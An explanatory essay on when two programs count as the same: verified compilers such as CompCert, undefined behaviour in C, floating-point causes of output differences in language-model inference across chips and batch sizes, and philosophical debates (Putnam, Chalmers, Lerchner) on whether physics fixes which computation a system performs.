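No procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. This follows from Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P and then returns the factorial of whatever number the user entered. If P stops, the new program computes factorials. If P runs forever, the new program never returns anything. So a procedure that could always tell whether the new program computes the same function as an ordinary factorial program could also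 tell whether P stops.

This limits what we can find out, but it doesn't make the relation vague, since two programs either agree on every input or they don't. We can often prove that two particular programs agree, as we can for the loop and self-calling versions of the factorial program if we ignore limits on the size of numbers. On a real laptop, the programmer could compare the two versions on every positive input whose factorial the machine can hold. If the result is a 32-bit number, those inputs are 1 to 12.

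## What compilers and processors keep and what they change

Compiler writers have to decide when two programs are the same. The laptop and the phone run different machine code, and the programmer relies on both versions doing what her source code specifies. A compiler bug can make her program fail even though every line she wrote is correct. Some computer scientists have therefore defined what a compiler must preserve and proved that a particular compiler preserves it.

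### What a verified compiler preserves

*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes a large part of CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language. CompCert comes with a proof, checked by a program called Coq, that the machine code behaves as the source program prescribes. According to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), CompCert was the first optimising C compiler with such a proof that was mature enough for industry. It appeals to makers of aircraft software, who could otherwise make a compiler easier to certify by switching off almost all its optimisations.

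Leroy defines a program's observable behaviour as whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", together with the sequence of its inputs and outputs. A program goes wrong when it attempts something that has no defined result. If someone enters 5 into the factorial program, it reads 5, writes 120 and finishes, and nothing else about the run counts as observable.

Leroy finds it too strict to require that the source program and the machine code have exactly the same possible behaviours. He calls this a bisimulation property, although it compares whole runs and so is weaker than Angius and Primiero's step-by-step matching. C sometimes lets operations run in more than one order, and each compiler picks one, so the machine code can have fewer possible behaviours than the source. Compilers also delete calculations whose results the program never uses. If a deleted calculation would have divided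 by zero, the source program goes wrong but the machine code doesn't.

With S for the source program and M for the machine code, the property Leroy wants is:

if S cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of M is also a possible behaviour of S.

To prove this, Leroy starts with the converse and shows that every behaviour of S, apart from going wrong, is also a behaviour of M. This is easier because he can follow a run of the source program and match it in the machine code as he goes. By itself, it would allow M to have behaviours that S lacks, but Leroy also proves that M has only one possible behaviour in a given environment. If M shares that behaviour with S, then M cannot do anything that S doesn't allow.

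*Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) gives a later version of the theorem, which also covers source programs that go wrong. For those programs, the machine code must have the same inputs and outputs as the source up to the failure, but it may keep running after that.

Leroy also considers a looser standard, under which the machine code only has to meet the same specification as the source, even if the two produce different output. He prefers not to rely on this standard because changing the specification could mean redoing the proof.

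The theorem covers only inputs, outputs and how the program ends. The machine code may take a microsecond or a week, store its numbers anywhere in memory, and go through different steps. These differences sometimes matter. For example, a password checker that compares letters one at a time takes longer when the first few letters are right, and an attacker who measures the delay can work out the password. A compiler could introduce such a delay without violating the theorem. The proof is also about a mathematical description of the processor, so it assumes, as Angius and Primiero do, that the hardware behaves as described.

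Faithful translation can't serve as Frege's relation R, because it holds in only one direction. Suppose a C program may print either AB or BA. The laptop's compiler might produce code that prints AB, and the phone's compiler code that prints BA. Both files are faithful translations of the same source text, but their outputs always differ. If the program has only one possible behaviour, and no undefined behaviour, both files must behave that way. So whether one source text guarantees the same behaviour on two machines depends on how much the language leaves open.

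Engineers can also check each translation after the compiler produces it, instead of proving the compiler correct once. As with Yanofsky's point about programs that compute the same function, no checker can always tell whether a source program and its machine code match, so Leroy requires the checker to reject any pair it cannot show to match.

### What an optimising compiler removes

An optimising compiler changes a program to make it faster or smaller. Consider this piece of C, which prints a list of numbers:

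```
void show(int width, int height, int n) {
    int ratio = width / height;      /* never used */
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        printf("%d\n", i * (24 * 60) + width * height);
}
```

A compiler may translate it as though the programmer had written:

```
void show(int width, int height, int n) {
    int area = width * height;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        printf("%d\n", i * 1440 + area);
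}
```

The compiled program still prints the same lines, but the compiler has removed the division, because nothing depends on its result, and has worked out 24 × 60 in advance. It has also moved the multiplication of width by height before the loop, so a run that prints a hundred lines does it once instead of a hundred times.

If the height is 0, the original divides by zero, and C doesn't define what happens next. On an Intel processor the division instruction normally stops the program, while on a 64-bit ARM processor it gives 0 and the program continues. The optimised version never divides, so it runs on both.

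Optimisation can also remove a whole algorithm. If a program contains the line `printf("%d\n", factorial(5));`, a compiler may do the multiplications itself and produce machine code that just prints 120. The products 5, 20 and 60 are then calculated only on the programmer's machine, perhaps months before the user runs the program. The source text describes calculating a factorial, but the compiled program only outputs a stored result, like the table of stored answers.

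When the number comes from the user, the compiler can't calculate the factorial in advance, but it can still change the method. Common compilers such as GCC can turn the factorial program that calls itself into a loop that multiplies downwards. The machine code then computes that loop's intermediate products instead of the ones the source text prescribes. Two programs that look like different algorithms in C may therefore compile to almost identical files.

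Compilers preserve something close to weak equivalence, plus the order of inputs and outputs. They don't guarantee strong equivalence, so a functionalist who thinks the intermediate steps matter can't assume that compiling a program preserves them.

### Where the source text leaves the result open

The same C program can compute different functions on different machines, because a correct compiler can preserve only what the source program determines, and C programs often determine less than they seem to. The factorial program stores its result in an `int`, a whole number whose size C does not fix. On some small controllers, an `int` has 16 bits and can be at most 32,767, which is enough for 7! (5,040) but not for 8! (40,320). On most laptops and phones, it has 32 bits and can be at most 2,147,483,647, so the program works up to 12! and fails at 13!.

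When a number is too large, processors usually drop the bits that don't fit. With 16 bits, 8! comes out as −25,216, which is obviously wrong. With 32 bits, 13! comes out as 1,932,053,504 instead of 6,227,020,800, and a user could easily believe it.

C doesn't guarantee even these wrong answers. When a signed number (one that can be negative) overflows, or grows too large for its type, the C standard calls the result undefined behaviour and places no requirement on what the program does. Consider the test `x + 1 > x`, where x is an `int` that already has the largest possible value. If the processor drops the extra bit, x + 1 becomes a large negative number and the test is false. But a compiler may assume that overflow never happens and replace the test with "true". The same text on the same laptop can then give different answers when the programmer changes the optimisation setting. CompCert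 defines signed overflow as dropping the extra bits, so it preserves the behaviour of a more definite language than standard C.

C also doesn't specify the order in which some parts of an expression are evaluated. Suppose the function f prints A and returns 1, and the function g prints B and returns 2. The expression `f() + g()` always equals 3, but C lets the compiler call either function first, so the program may print AB or BA.

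Fractions cause a less visible problem. Computers usually store them in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the rest. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of additions can change the total. In the common 64-bit format:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

C groups `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` as `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3`, but it allows a machine to keep extra digits in intermediate results. Some older Intel processors held these results in 80 bits and rounded to 64 only at the end, which gives 0.6. Rounding to 64 bits after each addition gives 0.6000000000000001 instead, and C allows both results.

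Processors also differ in the order in which changes made by one part of a program become visible to another. Suppose a program has two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time, and `data` starts at 0. One thread sets `data` to 42 and then sets `ready` to 1. The other waits until `ready` is 1 and then prints `data`. On an Intel processor, the two changes become visible in the order the first thread made them, so the program prints 42, provided the compiler hasn't swapped the instructions. On an ARM processor, the change to `ready` may become visible first, and the program occasionally prints 0.

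The programmer can prevent this by marking `ready` as a shared variable and requiring the order she wants. The compiler then adds what the ARM processor needs to keep that order, while ordinary Intel instructions may already be enough. Without the mark, standard C again defines no result. Leroy's proof doesn't settle such cases because it covers only single-threaded machine code.

### The same model on different chips

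These small differences can spread far in large language models. Such a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the program computes a score for every possible token by multiplying and adding an enormous quantity of numbers, including the model's weights, which training has fixed. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, it always takes the token with the highest score. This choice involves no randomness, so one would expect the same weights and prompt to give the same text on any machine.

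They often don't, because the chips that run these models, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), split long sums into parts and add up the parts at the same time. How a chip splits a sum depends on its design and on how much work it has. Many systems also use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Near 1, the possible BF16 values are about 0.008 apart. If the two small numbers are added first, their total is just over half that gap, so the result rounds up to 1.0078125. If 1 comes earlier, each small number is rounded away, and the result is 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

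Yuan and colleagues tested four models of seven or eight billion weights with greedy decoding. They ran each model in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests processed together. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gave diverging answers to over 90 percent of 500 mathematics problems in BF16, but to only 2.2 percent in FP32.

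On a harder set of 30 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Each problem in this set counts for over three points, so the accuracy figure is less dramatic than it looks. On the 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. Most of the differences were in the wording and reasoning, and many left the final answer unchanged.

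A tiny difference can have this effect because two tokens sometimes have nearly equal scores. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" scored 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one configuration, while in another "have" scored 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64. Once one token differs, the program continues from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared requests that ran alone with the same requests under changing load. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched for long.

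Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, isolated the effect of the chip by running identical software on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, with one GPU and a batch size of 32 each time. Across three models and four problem sets, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different text on at least two of the chips. Some differences came from the prompt rather than the hardware. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so results changed when tests ran past midnight. This alone made up to 37.6 percent of the problems diverge until the researchers held the date constant.

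Other accelerators can agree closely on smaller tasks. *Mind the Gap: Revealing Inconsistencies Across Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2025) compared 100,000 artificially generated models on hardware from five makers and found that Intel's chip agreed with NVIDIA's on 99.6 percent of outputs, and AMD's chip agreed with NVIDIA's on 99.8 percent. These figures are consistent with Cooper and colleagues' results, because a long answer contains thousands of steps, and one disagreement can change everything after it.

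Even on one chip, a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one minute to the next. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 on Thinking Machines' research blog, *Connectionism*, Horace He and colleagues attribute this to how requests are batched. A service groups each request with whatever other requests arrive, and the size of the group affects how the chip splits its sums. They write that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison 2025). Many people had blamed parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU normally gives a result identical to the last bit. He and colleagues ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After they made the order of additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers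 were the same.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the load on the system. The model's answers to 33 of the problems changed.

The software that runs a model can matter more than the chip. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared six such programs on the same type of GPU with the same school problems. Depending on the program, one model scored between 73.31 and 84.76 percent, and another between 61.71 and 78.92. Repeating the test did not change the scores. Gaps this large in average scores probably come from more than rounding. The six programs ran "the same model" only in the sense that they started from the same published model.

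### A fault at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the quality of some answers dropped in August and early September of that year. One cause was a routing error that sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16 percent of requests to one model. Another cause was a wrong setting on the TPU servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

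The remaining fault came from a difference in precision. The models computed token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's processor works natively in 32 bits, and the compiler was allowed to convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and that token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic first treated this as a bug and worked around it. Its engineers later found that the compiler was behaving as intended, because a setting that allows extra precision was on by default.

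They then rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a compiler bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the error appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision, which it says reduced efficiency slightly.

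### What identical output costs

The simplest remedy is to use more precise numbers, but running everything in FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which makes disagreements rare but still possible. Cooper and colleagues found that ten times more precision gives only about ten times fewer changed tokens, so no level of precision eliminates the changes.

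Other remedies keep the additions in a set order. For example, He and colleagues rewrote the basic operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, now offers a mode that does this, and its *Batch Invariance* page explains that the mode disables certain optimisations. Gond and colleagues measured how much a similar mode slows another program, SGLang. When only one of eleven requests in progress needed a repeatable answer, output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

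Their own system runs the chip at full speed, recalculates the tokens of selected requests in batches of a fixed shape, and rolls back when the results differ. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of every batch fixed from the start. Xin and colleagues keep the fast operations but prevent the system from switching between them as the batch changes. Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, is meant to work across different chips. It fixes the order of additions in the largest part of the calculation and avoids the GPU's specialised matrix circuits, whose rounding NVIDIA doesn't document.

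| Remedy | What stays the same | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | Nothing for certain, but differences are much smaller | 34 percent less memory than full FP32 |
| New basic operations (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) | The order of additions, for any batch | 42 seconds for a task that took 26 |
| Checking and going back (Gond and colleagues) | The output of selected requests | Grows with the share of requests selected |
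| Fixed batches (*BlockLock*) | The shape of the batch | 5.4 to 6.9 percent more time |
| Fixed choice of operations (Xin and colleagues) | Which operation the system uses | 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token |
| ReproFuse (Cooper and colleagues) | The order and rounding of most additions, across chips | 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast |

These figures come from different models, machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. *CoRun* (2026), which also fixes the shape of batches, found that checking and going back works well when few requests need repeatable answers, but is slower than the new basic operations when all of them do.

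Xin and colleagues also found that nobody can tell from the source text which operations will agree, so engineers have to run them to find out. For one model, 18 different settings of an operation gave identical bits, but in another case, two settings that differed only in how they divided up the work disagreed on 31 of 32 results.

### Underspecified software or imperfect hardware

When two machines give different results for the same program, either the software allows both results or one of the machines ran it incorrectly. In Turner's view, a specification has authority over an artifact, so we can tell the two cases apart by checking whether either result breaks a rule in the specification.

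| Case | What the rules require | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| The program prints AB or BA | C permits both | Nowhere |
| 13! comes out wrong in 32 bits | C requires nothing, but the specification requires 6,227,020,800 | The program |
| The phone prints 0 instead of 42 | C and ARM's rules both permit it | The program |
| A model gives different text in a different batch | Usually nothing about the order of additions | Nowhere, unless someone promised identical text |
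| The most probable token drops out on a TPU | The compiler's setting permits extra precision | Anthropic's code, which assumed equal precision |
| The approximate method returns wrong tokens | The method should find the most probable tokens | The compiler |

Processors can also have faults, though none of these cases is an example. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided wrongly, because a table in its circuits lacked some entries. It gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, when the answer is about 1.33382. The rules for division determined the correct result, and the hardware got it wrong. Anthropic's routing error fits neither reading, because the requests went to servers with the wrong configuration. The changing date in Cooper and colleagues' tests doesn't fit either reading, because the input had changed.

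For language models, the remedies are good evidence that the software was underspecified, because more exact instructions would probably not have brought malfunctioning chips into agreement. Under ReproFuse, Cooper and colleagues got identical bits from all three chips in each of seven tests of the operations it controls. In full runs, one problem in one set still gave different text, which they traced to an operation whose order they hadn't fixed. The specialised matrix circuits are a harder case because their rounding differs between generations and has no published rule, but without a rule it is hard to say that any of the chips is rounding incorrectly.

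The mathematics behind the model uses exact numbers, for which the order of addition makes no difference, so it defines one set of scores. Treating those scores as the correct result is a coherent standard, and it explains why FP32 seems better than BF16 and not just different from it. But by that standard, every chip that rounds gets the scores slightly wrong, a laptop malfunctions when it adds 0.1 and 0.2, and hardly any program that uses fractions has ever run correctly. Engineers don't replace a GPU because it rounds. Anthropic writes that its standards for equivalence across platforms are strict, but its stated aim is that users get answers of the same quality, and two different texts can meet that aim.

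Whether two data centres run the same model depends on whether the order of additions is part of the model. If it is, a single GPU may switch programs whenever its load changes, even though nobody has changed the software. If it isn't, the model is a program with several permitted outputs, like one that may print either AB or BA, and two machines can both run it correctly yet give different answers to the same question.

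## Whether a machine's physics settles which program it runs

Anthropic's engineers knew which program their servers were supposed to run. Suppose instead that someone finds the factorial laptop without its source code or documentation, but can measure every voltage in it. Could she work out which program it is running, or would several programs fit her measurements equally well?

The mathematical theory of computation doesn't answer whether a machine's physics settles which program it runs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the theory deals with abstract machines and leaves open how they relate to physical ones. Wiggershaus, in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, writes that the last step from source code to execution differs in kind from the earlier ones. A compiler turns one string of symbols into another, but a processor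 that executes machine code is a physical object, and something has to connect its states to the symbols.

Philosophers usually start with a mapping, which pairs physical states of the machine with states of the program. On the laptop, the mapping might pair a pattern of charges in memory with the state in which the running product is 20 and n is 3. Suppose the machine goes from physical state p to p′, and the program's rules lead from state A to A′. If the mapping pairs p with A and p′ with A′, and the same holds at every other step, the machine implements the program. So far, this definition allows any mapping.

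### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam did more than almost anyone to popularize computational functionalism, but he turned against it in *Representation and Reality* (1988). In an appendix, he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings affect, for example through light or gravity. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

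Putnam assumed that an open system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because the influences on it keep changing. So we can record the complete state of a rock at five moments and pair these states with the ones that the factorial loop goes through when someone enters 5:

| Time | State of the rock | Running product | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r1 | 1 | 5 |
| 12:01 | r2 | 5 | 4 |
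| 12:02 | r3 | 20 | 3 |
| 12:03 | r4 | 60 | 2 |
| 12:04 | r5 | 120 | 1 |

Under this mapping, the rock has computed the factorial of 5. If a program returns to an earlier state, we can group several of the rock's states together to represent that state. For a light that blinks on, off, on, off, we define "on" as "r1 or r3" and "off" as "r2 or r4".

John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a 1980s word processor, because its molecules move in so many ways that some pattern of movement has WordStar's structure. Suber argued that every structure is software by imagining new machines that could read it, whereas Putnam and Searle only redescribed an existing object.

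Shagrir points out in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that these arguments imply that a person and a rock have the same functional organisation. Putnam also considered systems that have the right physical inputs and outputs, which a rock lacks. He argued that any such system implements every inner process that would produce the same behaviour. The table of stored factorials would then be running both the loop and the self-calling version. Strong equivalence would add nothing to weak equivalence, so Putnam concluded that functionalism, if true, would imply behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one behaves.

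### Chalmers's conditions

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that implementing a program puts strong constraints on a physical system. He requires the mapping to hold for inputs that did not occur as well as for the one that did. If the user had entered 6 instead of 5, the laptop would have gone through the products 6, 30, 120, 360 and 720. The rock fails this requirement because its mapping covers only the states it went through.

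This condition isn't enough by itself. A clock could have a hand that moves reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial that someone sets at the start. We can pair each combination of dial setting and hand position with a state of the factorial program, so that the hand's successive positions stand for the products the loop would compute for the number on the dial. The mapping then holds for settings that nobody chose, even though the clock does nothing except move its hand.

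Chalmers's second condition rules out the clock. It requires each component of the program's state to have its own physical part, and the parts to affect one another as the program prescribes. Chalmers calls an automaton whose states have components a combinatorial-state automaton. The factorial program's state has two components, the running product and n, and the laptop stores them in different places. Suppose the running product is 20 and n is 3. If an engineer resets the part that holds n to 1, the loop stops and the laptop returns 20. She can't make the same change to the clock, because no part of it holds n.

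Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) find this idea suggestive but think it needs a more exact account of how causes in the machine match steps in the program. They propose using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simpler description captures the causal structure of a more detailed one. Roughly, an engineer should get the same result in two ways. She can change part of the machine, let it run, and translate the outcome into the program's terms. Or she can translate the machine's state first, make the corresponding change to the program, and work out what the program does next.

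Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He holds only that, over a limited time, every open system implements a program's trace, which is the sequence of states for one particular input. He thinks this is still a problem for functionalists. He considers a robot whose program supposedly makes it conscious. Deleting the branches that the program doesn't use on this occasion would change nothing that actually happens in the robot, so it would be odd if the deletion changed its experience.

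Bishop's argument doesn't show that the rock runs the factorial program. A device that can only return 120 gives the same output as the factorial program when someone enters 5, but only the factorial program would have returned 720 for 6, which is a good reason to say that the device runs a different program. It is harder to say whether experience could depend on branches that never run, though a functionalist who accepts Chalmers's conditions has to say that it could.

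### One gate, two functions

Some ambiguity remains even when a mapping meets both conditions. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, take an example from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. A logic gate is a small circuit that turns input voltages into an output voltage. An AND gate gives "true" only if both inputs are true, and an OR gate gives "true" if at least one is. This gate is both, depending on which voltage we call "true":

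| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means true | If 0 V means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| | | | **AND** | **OR** |

Both descriptions cover all four pairs of inputs, including the three that don't occur on a given occasion. Each wire is also a separate part with its own effect on the output. So the gate satisfies Chalmers's conditions under both descriptions.

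Bishop and Nasuto note that larger circuits allow fewer consistent descriptions. But swapping every label in a circuit always produces another consistent description. In a machine that stores numbers from 0 to 255 in eight bits, swapping all the 0s and 1s turns each number n into 255 − n. If the machine computes factorials under the usual labels, it returns 120 for 5. Under the swapped labels, the same operation returns 135 for 250. The same circuit therefore also computes a second function, which has no practical use.

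One could reply that AND and OR are the same structure under different names, since swapping the labels turns one into the other. A gate with three voltage ranges, of a kind that Shagrir has discussed in his work, is harder to deal with in this way. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle otherwise. To describe it with only two symbols, we have to count the middle range as either 0 or 1. These are three of its nine combinations:

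| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Middle counts as 0 | Middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low | High | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The first grouping makes it an AND gate and the second an OR gate. This difference comes from which physical states each grouping counts as the same, not from swapping the labels 0 and 1, since low is 0 and high is 1 in both. Both groupings follow real differences in voltage.

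Shagrir argues that cases like this undermine the thesis that having the right computational structure is enough for a mind. If one physical system implements two complex automata at once, and each is enough for a mind, then the system has two different minds. A functionalist could accept this, but would then have to accept a second mind in any brain whose physical states can be grouped in another suitable way.

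Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf conclude more generally in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021) that, except in special cases, a physical system's behavior does not determine which function it computes. They warn neuroscientists that even a complete record of a group of neurons may fit more than one computation.

### Whether context or function removes the ambiguity

An engineer usually resolves the ambiguity by finding out what the gate is for. Suppose two people each have a key, turning a key puts 5 V on one of the gate's inputs, and a door opens when the gate's output is 5 V. The door opens only if both people turn their keys, so she will call it an AND gate. In a burglar alarm, opening one of two windows might drop an input to 0 V, and the siren might sound when the output is 0 V. The siren sounds if either window is open, so the same gate is an OR gate.

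Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation explicitly includes this kind of context. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate physical states according to a rule. The rule depends only on certain differences between the states, and different materials can provide those differences. Piccinini writes in his 2015 book, as quoted by Williams, that computational processes "can be defined independently of the physical media that implements them". On this account, a rock isn't a computer because computing isn't its function. For gates like the one above, Piccinini looks at how a component interacts with the larger system, without asking what its states represent. Shagrir thinks that what the states represent also matters.

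Context makes one description more useful, but it doesn't make the other false. "The door opens only if both people turn their keys" describes the gate as AND, and "the door stays shut if either person fails to turn their key" describes it as OR, but both sentences state the same facts. We prefer the first because we care about the door opening.

Appealing to function may not remove the ambiguity for brains either. Nobody designed brains, so mechanists such as Marcin Miłkowski appeal to natural selection, holding that a brain mechanism has a certain function because it helped the animal's ancestors survive. Bishop and Nasuto accept that this narrows the options, but they argue that evolution selects physical mechanisms, and that one mechanism with one evolved role can still fit several computational descriptions. For example, if a frog uses a circuit to catch flies, describing the circuit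 as an OR gate instead of an AND gate doesn't change how many flies the frog catches.

Relying on context also creates a problem for functionalists. Suppose the gate in the door and the gate in the alarm are physically identical and receive identical voltages. If their surroundings determine which computation they carry out, then two identical brains in different surroundings could also carry out different computations, and so have different experiences. Some philosophers accept that surroundings help determine what a thought is about, but it is harder to believe that they determine whether someone feels pain.

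Joe Dewhurst identifies computations only by the physical differences that a mechanism responds to, so he doesn't need to appeal to context. On his view, the gate in the first table carries out one computation, and "AND" and "OR" are labels that we add. In *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2021), Fresco and Miłkowski object that this gives up computational equivalence. An electrical gate responds to voltage and a hydraulic one to water pressure, so on Dewhurst's view they could never carry out the same computation. Fresco and Miłkowski think that a mechanist can avoid this result. If they are wrong, it is hard to say how one program could run on both kinds of machine.

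Piccinini has since changed his approach. *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out* describes how he and Neal Anderson replace the mechanistic framework with stricter conditions on the mapping itself. In their 2024 book, *The Physical Signature of Computation*, they try to say what distinguishes a laptop or a brain from a rock. Kersten (2026) opens his review, *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, with the same question. Their basic idea is that the physical system itself has to perform the computation that the mapping attributes to it. Putnam's rock fails this test because whoever drew up its table had to work out the factorial first.

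Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that computational claims could be informative even if Putnam were right that everything implements everything. When people say that a system computes something, they mean that it does so relative to some way of regarding it that is relevant at the time. Someone who says a passenger is sitting still means relative to the train, and the claim can be false even though everything is at rest relative to something. Similarly, most laptops aren't computing factorials right now, relative to the way engineers regard them.

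### Machine, program and agent

Wiggershaus thinks someone must decide what the physical system's objects and relations are before any mapping can begin. He cites the mathematician Max Newman's 1928 objection that if we are free to choose which collections of objects count as related, anything with enough parts has any structure we like. Physical theories can guide the choice, but people construct those theories.

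He concludes that computing systems are tools that people use to reason. In effect, this makes implementation a relation between a machine, a program and an agent who uses the machine to carry out the program. The agent assigns the machine a mathematical function, for instance by deciding that 5 V means "true". She also gives it a purpose, which makes some of its results correct and others faulty. Two people can assign different functions to a gate and still agree that it is faulty. If a gate returns 5 V for inputs of 0 V and 5 V, it is faulty as an AND gate for someone who takes 5 V to mean "true", and faulty as an OR gate for someone who takes 5 V to mean "false".

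Bishop and Nasuto describe a case in which the machine and the program stay the same but the use changes. A chess program normally controls the positions of pieces in a game. An artist could instead connect it to a strip of coloured lamps, with one lamp for each square and a colour for each kind of piece. They say there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. This seems to confuse what a program is used for with which program is running. Whether the program is playing chess depends on its use, but someone could check that the same machine code is running in both cases without knowing what either setup was for.

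Wiggershaus's account suits laptops, which people make to use, but it gives odd results for brains. If nobody uses a brain as a computer, then on this account it doesn't compute. If its owner uses it as a computer, she apparently has to be an agent before her brain can carry out the computations that supposedly make her an agent.

### The abstraction fallacy

Two papers from 2026 use the role of the agent to argue against computational functionalism. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, claims that computation depends on a conscious being and so cannot produce one. He works at Google DeepMind, though his paper says that it doesn't reflect his employer's views, as PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports. His argument goes roughly like this:

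1. The physical quantities in a computer, such as voltages, vary continuously. A circuit may settle into a few stable states, but these are not yet symbols.
2. To get symbols, someone has to assign the stable states to a finite set such as 0 and 1, and treat slightly different states as the same symbol. Lerchner calls this alphabetization.
3. Only a being with experiences can do this, because it needs concepts, and concepts come from experience. He calls this being the mapmaker.
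4. So computation presupposes consciousness.
5. So computation cannot be what brings consciousness into existence.

According to Lerchner, functionalists think physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. He thinks physics gives rise to consciousness, which allows people to form concepts and then assign symbols to them. The abstraction fallacy is mistaking the resulting description for the physical process.

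To show that physics doesn't determine the symbols, Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to read it, the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards, or a list of share prices. He also argues that what the symbols mean has no effect on the machine. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, he writes, not because something hurts. Similarly, a computer that simulates photosynthesis produces no glucose.

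Bishop and Nasuto agree with most of this but regard it as the latest version of an old argument, which they trace back through Searle. They add that physical facts don't determine where a computing system begins and ends, or which of its conditions count as states. They also extend the argument to the mechanistic account. If a brain and a chip carry out the same computation, the computation must be something they share, which makes it an abstract type. Requiring the right sort of mechanism narrows the type, but someone still has to decide which systems belong to it.

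Bishop and Nasuto also defend Bishop's "Dancing with Pixies" argument. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, and any physical system implements any computation over a limited time, then rocks and clouds are conscious. They find this absurd and reject the first premise, though someone who accepts Chalmers's conditions can reject the second instead.

Neither paper says only living things could be conscious. Lerchner allows that an artificial system with the right physical constitution could be. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that biological brains are not magical, but Lerchner can agree with that. Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends on metabolism, or more exactly on the way a living thing produces and maintains itself.

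Ron Chrisley, in an objection that Bishop and Nasuto discuss, argues against drawing too much from such arguments. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, but this doesn't mean that a McLaren can't win one, or that the car makes no difference. Computation might similarly be one of several conditions necessary for consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes alone would then account for the consciousness, and "computation" would only be a way of describing them. This reply succeeds only if computation is nothing more than a description.

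### The premise a functionalist rejects

The two papers share an argument that we can state without the mapmaker:

1. Which computation a system carries out depends on someone's choice of states and boundaries.
2. Whether a system is conscious does not depend on anyone's choice.
3. So carrying out a computation cannot be what makes a system conscious.

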